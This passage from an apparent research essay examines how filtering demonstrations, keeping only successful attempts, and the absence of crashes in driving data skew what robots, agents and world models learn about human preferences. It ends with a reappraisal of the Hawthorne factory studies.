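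They also asked five older adults at a retirement facility to teach a robot to open a microwave. Each person gave 15 to 20 demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned a general-purpose robot model on each person's demonstrations. The robot opened the microwave in 15% of attempts on average when the model was trained on all of a person's demonstrations, and in 38% when it was trained on only the best-scoring 60%.

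However, W probably does not measure smoothness at all. By Parseval's theorem for Fourier transforms, the squared strengths of all the frequencies add up to the number of samples times the sum of the squared positions. That sum doesn't depend on the order of the positions, so randomly shuffling them would leave W unchanged. Following the same path at half speed, though, would double the number of samples and roughly quadruple W. Some ways of scaling the transform would weaken or remove this effect, and the published formula doesn't specify the scaling. If the code follows the formula, W may have worked largely by picking out quick runs.

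### What the smoothness scores reward

SAL has a similar problem. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) tested how often a score ranks a random run by a better operator above one by a worse operator, where guessing gives 50%. On Can, SAL got 95.2%, but ranking runs by duration alone got 95.7%. Among runs of similar length, SAL fell to 63%, which is not clearly better than guessing, although only seven of those runs came from worse operators. SAL tracked duration just as closely on Square.

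In a small artificial example, Bassi used SAL and TED to score a quick pick-and-place movement, the same movement at half speed, and the quick movement with a correction before the grasp, in which the hand lifts, shifts sideways and comes down again. SAL penalised the slow version most, while TED penalised the one with the correction most.

Bassi also trained robots on filtered halves of 3,900 machine-generated Can runs, of which only 18% had succeeded. Robots trained on the half TED selected succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% for robots trained on a random half. In the one failed run Bassi examined closely, the hand mostly hovered while the gripper opened and closed. A smooth curve fits hovering well, so TED rated this run cleaner than a successful one with a long swing down to the can. This is a harsh test of TED, because Kulkarni and colleagues assume that someone has already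 removed the failures, and Bassi had to rebuild the score from its published description. The result doesn't cancel the gains in the table, but it weakens the explanation that they come from recognising skill.

Filtering demonstrations with a score that detects bad ones may not improve the robot. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (Bedi, 2026) tested this on one fault in one task, using 80 simulated runs. In 64 of them, the gripper let go of a bowl too early. Seven filters each kept 60 runs. The filter that best detected the fault produced a robot that succeeded 13% of the time, while a much weaker detector produced one that succeeded 90% of the time. Every filter had to keep at least 44 faulty runs, so the result must have depended heavily on which ones it kept. A companion study, *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026), found that scores computed from actions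 alone missed structural errors of this kind and did not help the robot when used as filters.

These audits measure side effects on task success. None of the studies in this section fits a reward function to the demonstrations before and after filtering, so they do not show how much a quality filter changes the inferred values. The retention formula can at least indicate the direction of the change.

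### Care that looks like clumsiness

An operator may hesitate because they lost track of the gripper or because they were checking whether a cup was full, and the recorded movement can be identical. Sojib and colleagues list prolonged pauses and abrupt corrections among the signs of a non-expert, but they also say that non-expert runs show robots how to recover from mistakes. A score based on motion alone can't separate the useful corrections from the rest.

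Suppose operators pause to check before moving 50% of full cups and 10% of empty ones. In log-odds, fullness adds 2.20 to the value of checking. A smoothness filter then keeps 80% of runs without a pause, 60% of runs with a pause over an empty cup, and 10% of runs with a pause over a full cup, because checking a full cup takes longer than glancing at an empty one. Pauses now appear in 11% of the remaining full-cup runs and 8% of the remaining empty-cup runs, and the apparent effect of fullness drops to 0.41. A system that inferred rewards from this dataset would greatly underestimate how much more people value checking a full cup than an empty one.

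Here, whether a run is kept depends on the circumstances as well as the choice, so the distortion extends beyond the constant terms. There is some evidence that real filters behave this way. Kulkarni and colleagues found that runs operators had rated as easier got better SAL (smoothness) scores. A filter that keeps the smoothest runs will therefore tend to discard difficult situations, which are often where people's priorities show.

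In the Bookshelf task, people pulled the book out vertically when another lay on top, which kept the upper book from falling. The quality score that Agia and colleagues added to CUPID ranked horizontal pulls higher because they varied less. If a filter removed enough of the vertical pulls, the data would contain little evidence that anyone minded dropping the upper book.

### Losing one of two good strategies

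Kulkarni and colleagues justify their filter with a formula that splits a learner's expected error into the learner's own inaccuracy and a "noise floor", which is the variation in what people do in the same situation. Dropping some of the demonstrations can remove that variation, which no amount of training can do.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses this variation as evidence of what operators value. If 50 operators carry a box around the left of a table and 50 around the right, the inferred difference in value between the routes is zero under a model of noisily rational choice. Suppose a filter keeps 45 of the left runs and 5 of the right, perhaps because the right path has an extra bend. The inferred difference becomes ln 9, or 2.20. A robot with that reward function would accept a delay or make someone step aside in order to go left, even though nobody cared which way it went.

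Kulkarni and colleagues' main calculation assumes that clean and noisy demonstrators aim for the same average action and differ only in execution. They acknowledge that the averages may also differ. The assumption of equal averages fails when people have two good ways to do something.

CUPID can have the same effect for a better reason. In TuckBox, sliding had stopped working, so it made sense to train the robot on fewer sliding runs. But a system that inferred values from the remaining runs could conclude that the demonstrators disliked sliding, when they had never handled the altered bin. Even the original two-to-one ratio is weak evidence of anyone's preferences, because the researchers built this dataset to test the filter. Rewarding variety, as TUCO does, makes a useful strategy less likely to disappear altogether, but it doesn't preserve the proportions. A method that one operator in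 ten chose could end up looking as popular as the alternative.

### Whether a robot needs the poor runs

A roboticist could reply that dropping poor runs distorts nothing, because a robot is meant to do its task well. This seems right for fumbles. Under RINSE's scoring, demonstrations were smoothest when people guided the arm by hand, less smooth with virtual-reality controllers, and least smooth with a space mouse. People's values presumably don't change with the controller, so much of the roughness must come from the equipment. A reward-learning system that treated every jolt as a choice would wrongly infer that people don't mind jolts, and removing those runs could improve its estimate. A robot that opens the microwave 15% of the time is also little use to an older person, however much it has learned about their habits.

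Each filter needs a standard for what counts as doing a task well, and choosing that standard is a value judgement. For CUPID, the standard is whatever the success test counts. If the test checks only whether the can is in the right bin, a robot scores +1 whether it throws the can in or sets it down gently. Mandlekar and colleagues likewise judged their robots by success rate, and left subjective measures such as safety to future work. In *Quality over Quantity*, whoever picks the validation runs sets the standard. The smoothness scores favour fast, direct movements, which suit a factory better than a kitchen with a toddler in it.

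The reply is therefore convincing when everyone agrees on the outcome and the discarded runs differ from the rest only in skill. It is weaker when the person the robot will serve cares how the task is done. The microwave study's example of an expert was one of the researchers, and its example of a non-expert was an older participant. The filter dropped 40% of each participant's runs. In some of those, the participant was surely struggling with the controls. But if a participant opened the door slowly in case something hot was inside, the filter would have been more likely to drop that run than a quick one.

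A sensible compromise is to train the robot's movements on the filtered runs and infer people's preferences from the full set. This is easier than it would be with Tesla's clips because the scoring formulas are published, so anyone with the full dataset can recompute the scores and see which runs the filter removed.

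## Training only on attempts that succeeded

The quality scores described above mostly rank attempts that have already succeeded. Before that stage, developers often throw away the attempts that failed. *Success conditioning* means training a system to imitate only attempts that reached a desired outcome. The developer only needs a test of whether each attempt worked, so nobody has to judge how it looked.

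Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, finds the practice across machine learning under several names. Developers of language models sample many answers, keep the high-scoring ones and train on those. Some reasoning models learn from their own worked solutions, provided the final answer was right. In robotics, automatic success detectors filter the data that robots collect on their own. A related method, Decision Transformer, trains a network to predict actions from the situation and the total reward that followed. To get good actions, the user then specifies a high total. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams adapting general-purpose robot models to new tasks typically discard operators' failed attempts as noise.

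The retention formula applies here too, with each action's success rate as its retention probability.

### Easier tasks survive

Some of the clearest evidence comes from language-model agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, such as finding a product on a shopping site. AgentInstruct, a dataset for training them, contains 1,866 attempts at six kinds of task. The attempts came from GPT models instead of people, but the filter works the same way. *AGENTBANK* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 90% of the attempts generated for AgentInstruct were discarded because GPT had failed. The paper calls the consequence *difficulty bias*. Discarding failures leaves only the tasks GPT could solve, so the training set is easier than the tasks the agent will face.

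Song and colleagues tested for this bias on WebShop, a simulated online shop. An untrained Llama 2 model scored 17.8 out of 100 on tasks taken from AgentInstruct and 15.8 on the shop's original test tasks, so the surviving tasks seem somewhat easier. But the bias made little difference to the results of training. The model scored 62.4 on the original test after training on 300 attempts from AgentInstruct, and 62.8 after training on 300 from AgentBank, the dataset they built to reduce the bias. GPT-4 succeeds fairly often at WebShop, so the bias could be worse in tasks where GPT-4 usually fails.

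AgentBank recovers some failed attempts through *answer forcing*. The researchers show GPT-4 its failed attempt and the correct answer, ask it to try again, and run the new attempt to check that it works. Human judges compared 100 recovered attempts at database queries with ordinary successful ones. They rated 73 pairs as ties, preferred the recovered attempt in 11 and preferred the ordinary one in 16. But when GPT-4 already knows the answer, it may skip the searching and checking it would otherwise need. AgentBank still drops failed attempts at several kinds of question, so some difficulty bias probably remains.

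Keeping only successful attempts can shift robot data toward easier tasks. Park and colleagues had operators steer a simulated arm to plug chargers into a power strip. The operators succeeded in 137 of 180 attempts with a two-socket strip and in 95 of 270 with a three-socket strip. If the researchers had kept only the successes, the two-socket strip's share of the data would have risen from 40% to 59%.

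### Copying luck

An attempt can also succeed by luck, and filtering by outcome doesn't separate luck from good judgement. Suppose people choose equally often between a safe option that returns 1 and a gamble that returns 5 or loses 15 with equal chance. The gamble loses 5 on average. Out of 1,000 records, 500 show the safe option, 250 show a winning gamble and 250 show a losing one. A developer who wants the best possible performance keeps only the records with a return of 5, which are all winning gambles. A system that copies these records will always gamble and lose 5 on average, whereas the people in the original records lost 2 on average.

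*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that more data does not solve this problem. However many records the developer collects, the losing gambles are missing, so the gamble appears to pay every time. In the paper's small test, the data contained equal shares of a safe option that always paid 1 and two gambles. One of the gambles paid 1 half the time but had an average return of −2.5. Among records with a return of exactly 1, a third come from that gamble. A system that copies those records averages −0.17, while always choosing the safe option would return 1.

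The researchers found the same problem in games. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. Half the training games came from a program that played only in that column, and many of its wins therefore depended on the opponent's lapses. In a version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, Decision Transformer won at most 57% of games. Its performance stayed about the same whether they trained it on 5% of the data or all five million steps.

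Their remedy, ESPER, groups attempts by what the player did and tries to keep luck from influencing the groups. One network assigns attempts to groups, and another uses the groups to help predict what the game will do next. Training penalises groupings that improve those predictions, because such groupings must contain information about chance events. The system then learns from each group's average return. In the worked example, all 500 gambles would fall into one group labelled −5, and a system asked for a good return would choose the safe option. ESPER won 81% of the 2048 games. But ESPER can compute a fair average only if the dataset still includes the losing attempts.

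### What the filter guarantees

Russo's paper reaches a more favourable result. Suppose every attempt either succeeds or fails, and a system exactly copies how people acted in the attempts that succeeded. Russo proved that its success rate can't be lower than theirs, and also worked out how much higher it will be. In any given situation,

gain in success rate / original success rate = variance of success rates across actions / (average success rate)²

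Russo calls the right-hand side *action-influence*. It measures how much success depends on the action chosen, and it is zero if every action works equally well or if people always do the same thing. In a task with several steps, the equation gives the gain from changing one step and then carrying on as before. Changing every step gains at least as much.

Russo's example has two options, which succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. People choose each option half the time, so they succeed in 50% of attempts. If only the successful attempts are kept, the options make up 49.5% and 50.5% of the records. A system that copies these proportions succeeds with probability 0.50005, a gain of 0.00005. Always choosing the better option would gain 0.005, so filtering achieves only 1% of the possible improvement.

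When success conditioning fails in this way, it changes almost nothing. It also increases the share of good but unusual methods only slowly. If people use a method in 1% of attempts and it always works, while half of all attempts succeed, filtering raises the method's share to only 2%.

The theorem assumes perfect copying, which real systems with limited data can't achieve. Chance is also a problem in tasks with several steps, because successful attempts pass through situations that good luck helped to produce, and a system that copies the actions may never reach those situations. This problem affects language models less, because they just add each new piece of text to the text before it.

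The theorem also assumes that the recorded situation includes whatever guided the choice. A cook may turn the heat down because of a smell that no camera records. A robot that copies the cook from video could do worse than the cook, whether or not failed attempts are filtered out.

### One gamble, four filters

Paster and colleagues warn that filtering on high returns can make a system worse, while Russo proves that filtering on success can't do so. Both are right, as the gamble shows. The table shows the results of filtering the same 1,000 records in four ways.

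| Records the developer keeps | Number kept | Share that are gambles | Average return of a system that copies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1,000 | 50% | −2.00 |
| Each with a probability that rises in proportion to its return | 650 | 38% | −1.31 |
| Those with a positive return | 750 | 33% | −1.00 |
| Those with a return of 5 | 250 | 100% | −5.00 |

If the developer keeps only attempts with a return of 5, the chance of a return of 5 doubles from 25% to 50%, consistent with the theorem, but the average return falls from −2 to −5. The theorem's guarantee covers only the success rate that the developer filtered on, and a return of 5 was the wrong definition of success for someone who cares about the average.

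Russo suggests a definition of success under which filtering never lowers the average return. The developer rescales returns to run from 0 to 1 and treats each as the probability that the attempt counts as a success. In the example, a loss becomes 0, the safe option 0.8 and a win 1. Filtering this way raises the average return from −2 to −1.31, as the second row of the table shows.

A cut-off can do even better, as the third row shows, because it separates good options from bad ones more sharply. Russo found the same in a simulation with 100 options. One reliably gave a reward of about 0.9, while the other 99 averaged 0.5 but often gave rewards close to 0 or 1. Moderately high cut-offs beat the rescaled labels. Very high ones selected the volatile options and made the average reward worse than with no filter.

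Repeating the process also helps if the definition of success is sound. If the system trained on positive returns makes new attempts and the developer filters them the same way, gambles fall to 20% of the records, and to 11% after another round. This requires new attempts, which a fixed archive of people's recordings can't provide.

### Reading values off the survivors

Neither result justifies treating the surviving attempts as evidence of what people value. In the example, people choose the safe option and the gamble equally often, so the true gap in value is zero under noisily rational choice with β = 1. If the developer keeps only positive returns, safe choices outnumber gambles two to one, and a system infers that people value the safe option more by ln 2, or about 0.69. If the developer instead keeps only returns of 5, the system infers that the same people would never take the safe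 option.

In each case the shift is the log of the ratio of the two options' success rates. People often consider the risk of failure when they choose, and the filter then counts that risk a second time.

Russo's theorem makes this hard to avoid. In any given situation, action-influence equals both the relative gain in success and the chi-squared divergence between filtered and original behaviour, a standard measure of how much the filter has changed each action's share. If the target is ordinary behaviour, a filter can therefore make a system more successful only by misrepresenting what people did, and a larger gain requires a larger misrepresentation.

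When people fail by accident, their successes are better evidence of what they wanted, but sometimes people fail on purpose. Suppose operators make 1,000 attempts to pack a box, and in 100 of them a child reaches in. The operators stop and abandon the box in 80 of those cases and carry on in the other 20. They finish every box they don't abandon. If success means a packed box, the filter deletes all 80 recordings in which someone stopped. A system that inferred values from the remaining 920 would conclude that people never stop when a child reaches in.

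The theorem still holds here, because a robot that copied the 920 recordings perfectly would finish 100% of its boxes instead of 92%. This is worrying because a team that looked only at the completion rate would think the filter had worked.

### Adding failures without copying them

The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, November 2026) lists recordings of failure and recovery among the kinds of robot data that are still scarce. Some recent projects have put failures back into training, and the results depend heavily on how they did it.

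The simplest alternative is to train on every attempt and tell the system which ones failed. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FailPatch*, tried this with π0.5, a general-purpose robot model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They added a line to each instruction marking the attempt as a success or a failure, then asked the trained robot for success. The average success rate on four simulated tasks fell from 49.5% to 40.75%. When they labelled short stretches of movement instead of whole attempts, it fell only to 46.0%. Each average covers 400 attempts, so the first drop is probably real, while the second could be due to chance. Park and colleagues saw larger drops with an earlier model, π0. When they trained it on both kinds of attempt, with the outcome as an input, its success rate fell from 47.7% to 30.0% at plugging in chargers and from 67.5% to 50.8%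 at packing a drawer.

A likely reason failed attempts are hard to learn from is that most of each attempt is fine. The robot may reach correctly for a bowl, grip it well and then put it down in the wrong place. If the whole attempt is labelled a failure, the robot learns to associate good reaching with failing. Labelling shorter stretches avoids some of this, but a failed movement still doesn't show the robot what it should have done.

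More successful methods use failures to judge actions or plans, or to detect when something is going wrong. RECAP, which the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced in November 2025, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by human experts. A separate network learns to predict how well an attempt will go from any point onwards. It then marks each action according to whether things went better or worse than predicted, so a good action in a failed attempt can still count as good. The robot trains on all the marked actions and, when deployed, produces the kind marked as better. Physical Intelligence tested RECAP on tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso, and reported that on some of the hardest ones it more than doubled the work done in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate.

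Park and colleagues use failed demonstrations only for planning. Their system, VINE, has a planner that breaks an instruction into steps, such as moving a box aside before putting something in a drawer. The planner simulates several sequences of steps and estimates the probability that each will reach the goal without an irrecoverable failure. It learns these estimates from both successful and failed demonstrations, while the controller that moves the arm learns only from successes.

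VINE succeeded in 61.1% of attempts at plugging in chargers and 75.2% at packing drawers, compared with 50.0% and 66.3% for a version without failure data. The gains were larger with unfamiliar objects and layouts, where success rose from 28.9% to 42.2% for chargers and from 52.5% to 67.5% for drawers. However, the version without failure data ranked its plans by the planner's confidence in its own wording, not by a trained estimate of success. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the failure data and how much from having a trained estimate. On another set of four simulated tasks, VINE improved on a fine-tuned π0 by less than two percentage points.

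Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, do train a network to imitate failures, but the robot uses it as a guide to what to avoid. Their method, AFIL, works with robot models that start from random noise and refine it into a movement over several rounds. In each round, one network proposes a refinement s based on successful attempts, and another proposes a refinement f based on failed ones. The robot uses

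s − λf, where λ = α(1 − cos(s, f))

and α sets the overall strength. If the two proposals point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and λ is zero, so the failures have no influence. This typically happens early in a task, when successful and failed attempts both reach towards the object. As the proposals diverge, λ grows and pushes the movement away from the failure.

Across five simulated tasks, a robot trained only on successes had an average success rate of 56%. Adding failed attempts that a motion planner had corrected raised this to 70%, and AFIL raised it to 80%. More than half of the improvement came from showing the robot how to recover, which is still imitating success. On LIBERO, a common benchmark where π0.5 already scored 96.9%, AFIL scored 98.4%. In a small test on a real arm, the same trained model picked up a cube in 25 of 50 attempts with the failure guidance off and in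 46 of 50 with it on.

After their experiment with labels, Yu and colleagues propose FailPatch, which uses failures to decide when the robot should change course. They leave the original model untouched and add eight small correction modules, plus an option to do nothing. Successful demonstrations teach the modules which movements are possible. Another AI model marks the moment when each failed attempt started to go wrong. The system learns to leave the robot alone until that moment, and then to shift the robot's internal state towards states from successful attempts.

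With 50 successful and 50 failed attempts per task, FailPatch raised the average score in simulation from 49.5% to 60.5%. The average rose from 28.0% to 37.5% in scenes with random changes, and from 41.1% to 57.8% on three real tasks. The same modules trained on demonstrations alone scored 49.25% in the main simulation, so the extra network capacity doesn't explain the gain there.

These methods make robots more reliable, but they do little to correct what a system infers about people. AFIL and FailPatch learn from the robot's own failures, which contain no human choices. RECAP also relies on the robot's attempts, although an expert's interventions could show what that expert was unwilling to let happen. VINE uses people's failed attempts, but in the charger task the researchers fixed the orders in which operators inserted the plugs, so the recordings provide little evidence of which order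 anyone preferred. To learn from the operators who stopped for the child's hand, a team would have to keep those recordings and note why each attempt ended.

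## Driving records that contain almost no crashes

Driving data is mostly missing the worst outcomes even if a team keeps everything it records, whereas robotics data lacks failed attempts only if a team chooses to discard them. The gap in driving data is a particular problem for *driving world models*, which generate the likely next seconds of video for a given manoeuvre.

*Vista* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known example. It starts from a view of the road and random noise, and refines the noise into 25 frames of video at ten frames a second. The user can specify the manoeuvre as a path, a steering angle and speed, a destination point or a simple command such as "turn left". A car could choose between two manoeuvres by generating a video of each and comparing their scores, but this only works if the video of a dangerous manoeuvre shows the danger.

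### Why the crashes are missing

Vista learned from 1,740 hours of driving video. A similar model, introduced in *GEM* (2024), learned from over 3,200 hours, plus drone footage and first-person video of people's activities. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a November study from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, explains why the usual driving datasets contain almost no collisions. Crashes are rare on public roads, and nobody can stage them at scale without unacceptable risk. The drivers who record the data also avert most conflicts before they get serious. So the dangerous moments that do get recorded nearly always end safely, and a model trained on them learns that such moments end well. This bias arises even if nobody chooses good clips, as Tesla does, or keeps only successful attempts.

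In *AD-R1*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025) had already called this problem "optimistic bias". A world model might make a pedestrian vanish when given a path aimed at them, or turn grass into asphalt when given a path across a lawn. To correct this, the team edited recorded scenes so that the car drives off the road or into something.

Systems that choose a car's actions directly have a similar gap. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes one trained only on successful simulated drives. In many cases it kept accelerating after a collision, because no training example showed what to do next.

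### Half a second before impact

The Wisconsin researchers took 100 scenes from MM-AU, a collection of real accident videos. In every scene, the car carrying the camera ends up in a collision. They started the predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each model received a single frame and the camera car's actual path, but nothing about how anyone else would move. Reviewers who didn't know which model had generated each video then recorded whether it showed a collision.

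Starting half a second before impact, Vista generated the collision in 9% of scenes, GEM in 12%, and the researchers' own *neutral world model* in 86%. Vista and GEM did even worse from earlier starting points. The researchers had trained their model on a near-even mix of MM-AU and nuScenes, a standard dataset of routine driving. Many MM-AU clips show the uneventful driving before an accident, so crash clips made up 41% of the training samples.

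The outcome is in little doubt so close to impact. Vista and GEM most often avoided the crash by moving the camera car off its given path, for example by slowing it down. In other videos, the two vehicles moved in step so that the gap never closed, or the scene froze. Together, these failures accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes. In most of the rest, the other road user changed course or speed, or disappeared. In one scene where a van crossed the road, Vista made the van vanish and GEM stopped the camera car.

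A model could also score well on this test by predicting crashes everywhere. On 50 uneventful MM-AU clips, the neutral model generated a false collision in 8%, compared with 2% for each of the others. On 100 nuScenes clips, no model exceeded 1%. Even a rate as low as 1% could be a nuisance in a car. If each clip covers about four seconds, it would mean about nine false collisions per hour of ordinary driving. The clips also showed routine driving rather than near misses, where a model trained on accidents is probably most likely to raise a false alarm.

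### Choosing between two manoeuvres

The researchers next tested whether better predictions lead to better choices. They used NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, and picked 200 scenes in which two driving systems proposed different paths and only one path succeeded. A world model generated a video of each path, and a formula scored the videos for safety, progress and comfort. The chosen paths averaged 0.637 on NAVSIM with Vista and 0.783 with the neutral model, while always choosing the better path would have averaged 0.959. Successful paths scored above 0.9 and failed ones below 0.2, so Vista must have picked the right path roughly 58–66% of the time and the neutral model roughly 77–82%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

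They also drove a research van towards a pedestrian dummy, which someone pulled across the road on a wheeled cart. From each of six trials, they selected five frames from before the dummy started to cross and five from while the driver was braking for it. For each frame, the world model had to choose between carrying on and braking, and the driver's action counted as correct.

| Stage | Frames | Vista correct | Neutral model correct |
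|---|---|---|---|
| Before the dummy crosses | 30 | 100% | 90% |
| While the dummy crosses | 30 | 30% | 100% |

The neutral model made three mistakes, all braking slightly early, whereas Vista made 21, all continuing to drive towards the dummy. This result is encouraging, but the 60 frames came from only six low-speed trials, so they are far from 60 independent tests. Neither model controlled the van, and the neutral model takes about 23 seconds to generate one video, which is far too slow for a moving car.

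### What else differed between the models

The accident videos can't be credited with the whole jump from 9% to 86%. The 100 test scenes came from the same collection as the neutral model's accident training clips, although they were different videos. The neutral model's training also put extra weight on the parts of the picture that contain other road users, and the researchers generated its videos with different settings. They tested a version without the extra weighting, but not one without the accident videos, which would have been the most informative comparison.

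The test may have put Vista at a disadvantage too. Vista can take three frames as input, which lets it estimate how fast things are moving, but the test gave it only one.

The path may even have revealed the crash. Each model received the camera car's position at four later points in the clip. In the half-second test, the frame spacing implies that all four points came after the impact, so the path could include the sudden stop caused by the crash. A model trained on accident videos could learn to associate such paths with collisions, but Vista and GEM had few chances to learn this.

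Other experiments isolate the effect of the training data better. In *StressDream*, Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026) compared the original Vista with a copy they had trained further on driving video, including collision clips. In their example of an imminent crash, the original made the other car disappear, while the copy showed the collision. Even when they adjusted the starting noise to steer the original towards a collision, its videos matched the description of a collision less well than the copy's unsteered videos did. So generating more videos with the original would probably not have helped much.

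In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) trained one model with and without clips from a driving simulator, where a program could steer and change speed at random without hurting anyone. On 300 NAVSIM scenes where one of two driving systems failed, the model scored 74.1 out of 100 with the simulated clips and 69.7 without them. Choosing by Vista's own estimates scored 59.2. The simulated clips therefore explain only 4.4 of the 14.9 points between Vista and the full model. Some of the neutral model's lead over Vista may likewise be unrelated to crashes.

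World models also have trouble with ordinary driving. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had eleven of them, including Vista, generate 16 futures for each of 200 recorded scenes, then compared measurements such as the distance to the car in front with those from the real recording. If a model gets the odds right, the real value is equally likely to take any of the 17 places in the ranking, so it should be the highest or lowest in 2/17 of cases, or 11.8%. It was the highest or lowest in 28–61% of cases, depending on the model, and in 51% for Vista. Vista also tended to move the camera car too short a distance, although in this test it had no path to follow. Some of the braking that saved it from collisions in the accident scenes may be the same fault.

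The evidence strongly suggests that the lack of crashes in training data makes world models too optimistic, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The Wisconsin researchers generated only one future per scene, so we can't tell from their results whether the neutral model gives crashes the right probability.

### Caution that looks like taste

The missing crashes also affect what a system infers about drivers' values. If drivers are modeled as noisily rational, their choices depend on expected reward, so a system that infers values from those choices has to predict where each action leads. If it never predicts a crash, it has to attribute slowing down to something other than avoiding crashes.

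The following example is constructed and is not a finding of the Wisconsin study. Suppose that driving fast is worth +1 if it goes well, because the driver arrives sooner, and −10 if it ends in a crash, which happens 10% of the time. Driving slowly is worth 0. The expected value of driving fast is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1

With β = 1, drivers who know the risk drive fast 47.5% of the time. Once the crashes are deleted, fast drives make up 44.9% of the remaining records, so the log-odds of driving fast are ln(0.449/0.551) = −0.2. An observer who has never seen a crash assumes that driving fast always goes well, and so infers that a fast drive without a crash is worth −0.2 to these drivers. Its true value to them is +1, so the observer has mistaken their caution for a mild dislike of saving time.

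The observer has made two mistakes, and one is much more serious than the other:

| What the observer takes into account | Inferred value of a fast drive that goes well |
|---|---|
| Neither the deleted records nor the crash risk | −0.2 |
| The deleted records only | −0.1 |
| The risk and cost of a crash only | +0.9 |
| Both | +1.0 |

The deletion changes the share of fast drives only slightly. Nearly all the error comes from the observer's belief that fast driving is safe.

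A crash risk of 10% is unrealistically high, but the problem remains at a realistic one. Suppose that only one fast drive in a million ends in a crash, and that a crash is worth about −1.1 million. The expected value is still −0.1, so drivers still choose to drive fast 47.5% of the time. Deleting the crashes now removes less than one record in a million, yet the observer still gets the sign wrong, inferring −0.1 instead of +1.

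The inferred value also gives wrong predictions for other roads. These drivers would go fast 73% of the time on a perfectly safe road, but only about 1% of the time if ice made half of all fast drives end in a crash. The observer predicts 45% in both cases because the observer sees no difference in risk. A car that acted on this estimate would drive too cautiously on the safe road, and on the icy one a small extra reason to hurry would be enough to make it drive fast.

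Adding crashes to the training data can cause the opposite error if the model then predicts them too often. In the original example, an observer who put the crash risk at 20% instead of 10% would infer a value of about +2.2 for a fast drive that goes well, more than twice the true value.

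## How much being observed changes behaviour, from the Hawthorne factory to hospital hand washing

A performance effect changes what people do when they are observed, whereas missing crashes, discarded failures and deleted clips distort only the record of what they did. Social scientists usually call this change in behaviour the *Hawthorne effect*, after a telephone factory near Chicago, although the factory's own data contain little sign of it. Better measurements come from hospitals, where staff on some wards clean their hands about three times as often when an auditor is in sight.

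### Lighting, relays and pay at the Hawthorne Works

Western Electric's Hawthorne Works, in Cicero, Illinois, employed roughly 30,000 people in the 1920s. In November 1924 the National Research Council, a US scientific body, began testing whether better lighting made workers there more productive. The tests covered three departments where women assembled relays, the switches in telephone exchanges, or wound coils of wire. *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (Levitt and List, 2009) reports that engineers varied the artificial light between 4 and 36 foot-candles, a unit of brightness. In the final tests, which ended in April 1927, they blacked out the windows and lowered the light in steps from 11.5 to 1.4 foot-candles.

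Around the same time, Homer Hibarger, a Hawthorne employee, dimmed the light for two women to 0.06 foot-candles, about as bright as moonlight. Roethlisberger and Dickson, who published the best-known account of the studies in 1939, wrote that the women kept up their output. But according to *Is there a Hawthorne effect?* (Geoffroy, 2019), output held steady at 0.08 foot-candles but dropped sharply at 0.06, and the women objected.

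A second series of studies ran from April 1927 to June 1932. Five women assembled relays in a separate room while researchers changed their breaks, hours and pay. Average weekly output per woman rose from 2,400 relays to about 3,000 by mid-1929. In autumn 1928 the researchers withdrew the breaks, snacks and shorter hours. Geoffroy notes that hourly output fell for four of the five women, but they were working longer weeks, and weekly output stayed at about 2,900. That weekly figure helped to inspire the claim that output rose even when conditions got worse.

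A lot had changed for these women besides the presence of researchers. Their pay now depended on the output of their own small group instead of a department of about a hundred. They assembled five types of relay, while the department handled 150. A machine clicked whenever one of them finished a relay, so they could hear how fast they were working. In January 1928 management also replaced the two women with the lowest output, and one of the replacements was the fastest assembler in the department.

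Two other studies help separate the effect of pay from that of observation. In one, five women stayed at their usual places in the department but received group pay for nine weeks. Their output rose by 12.6%, then fell by 16.4% when the company restored the old pay system. In the other, workers who split sheets of mica moved to a separate room but kept their usual pay. *The Real "Hawthorne Effect"* (Brannigan and Zwerman, 2001) describes their gains as modest and inconsistent. Both studies were tiny, but they suggest that money mattered more than attention. Brannigan and Zwerman argue against attributing the results in the original relay room to pay alone, because the women's relationships with each other and their supervisors changed at the same time.

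### How the popular story arose

The psychologist John French coined the term "Hawthorne effect" in a 1953 chapter on field experiments. He wrote that careful studies had tied the rise in output only to the women's special social position and treatment. In *Was There a Hawthorne Effect?*, Jones (1992) points out that French cited none of these studies, only Roethlisberger and Dickson's book, which contains no statistics beyond simple correlations. Several later textbooks told students that output rose whatever the researchers did, which Jones lists as an error.

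Geoffroy cites a survey of 21 bestselling organisational psychology textbooks. All of them described the lighting tests, but none mentioned the mica study or the second group of relay assemblers, the studies that best separate the effect of pay from the effect of attention. Brannigan and Zwerman think the story survived criticism because it offered an attractive picture of industry, in which managers stop intimidating workers and start to understand them.

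### What the original data show

For decades, researchers believed that the lighting data had been destroyed, but Levitt and List found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. Staff always changed the lights on a Sunday, when the factory was closed, so each new level of light began on a Monday. Output was higher on those Mondays than on the Saturdays before, but it rose just as much on Mondays when the lights had not changed, because Saturday output was always very low.

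The longer trends are also unconvincing. In the room where experiments continued, output peaked at around 20% above its starting level, but it also rose substantially in a second room where the experiments had stopped. Levitt and List conclude that the remarkable patterns in popular accounts are "entirely fictional".

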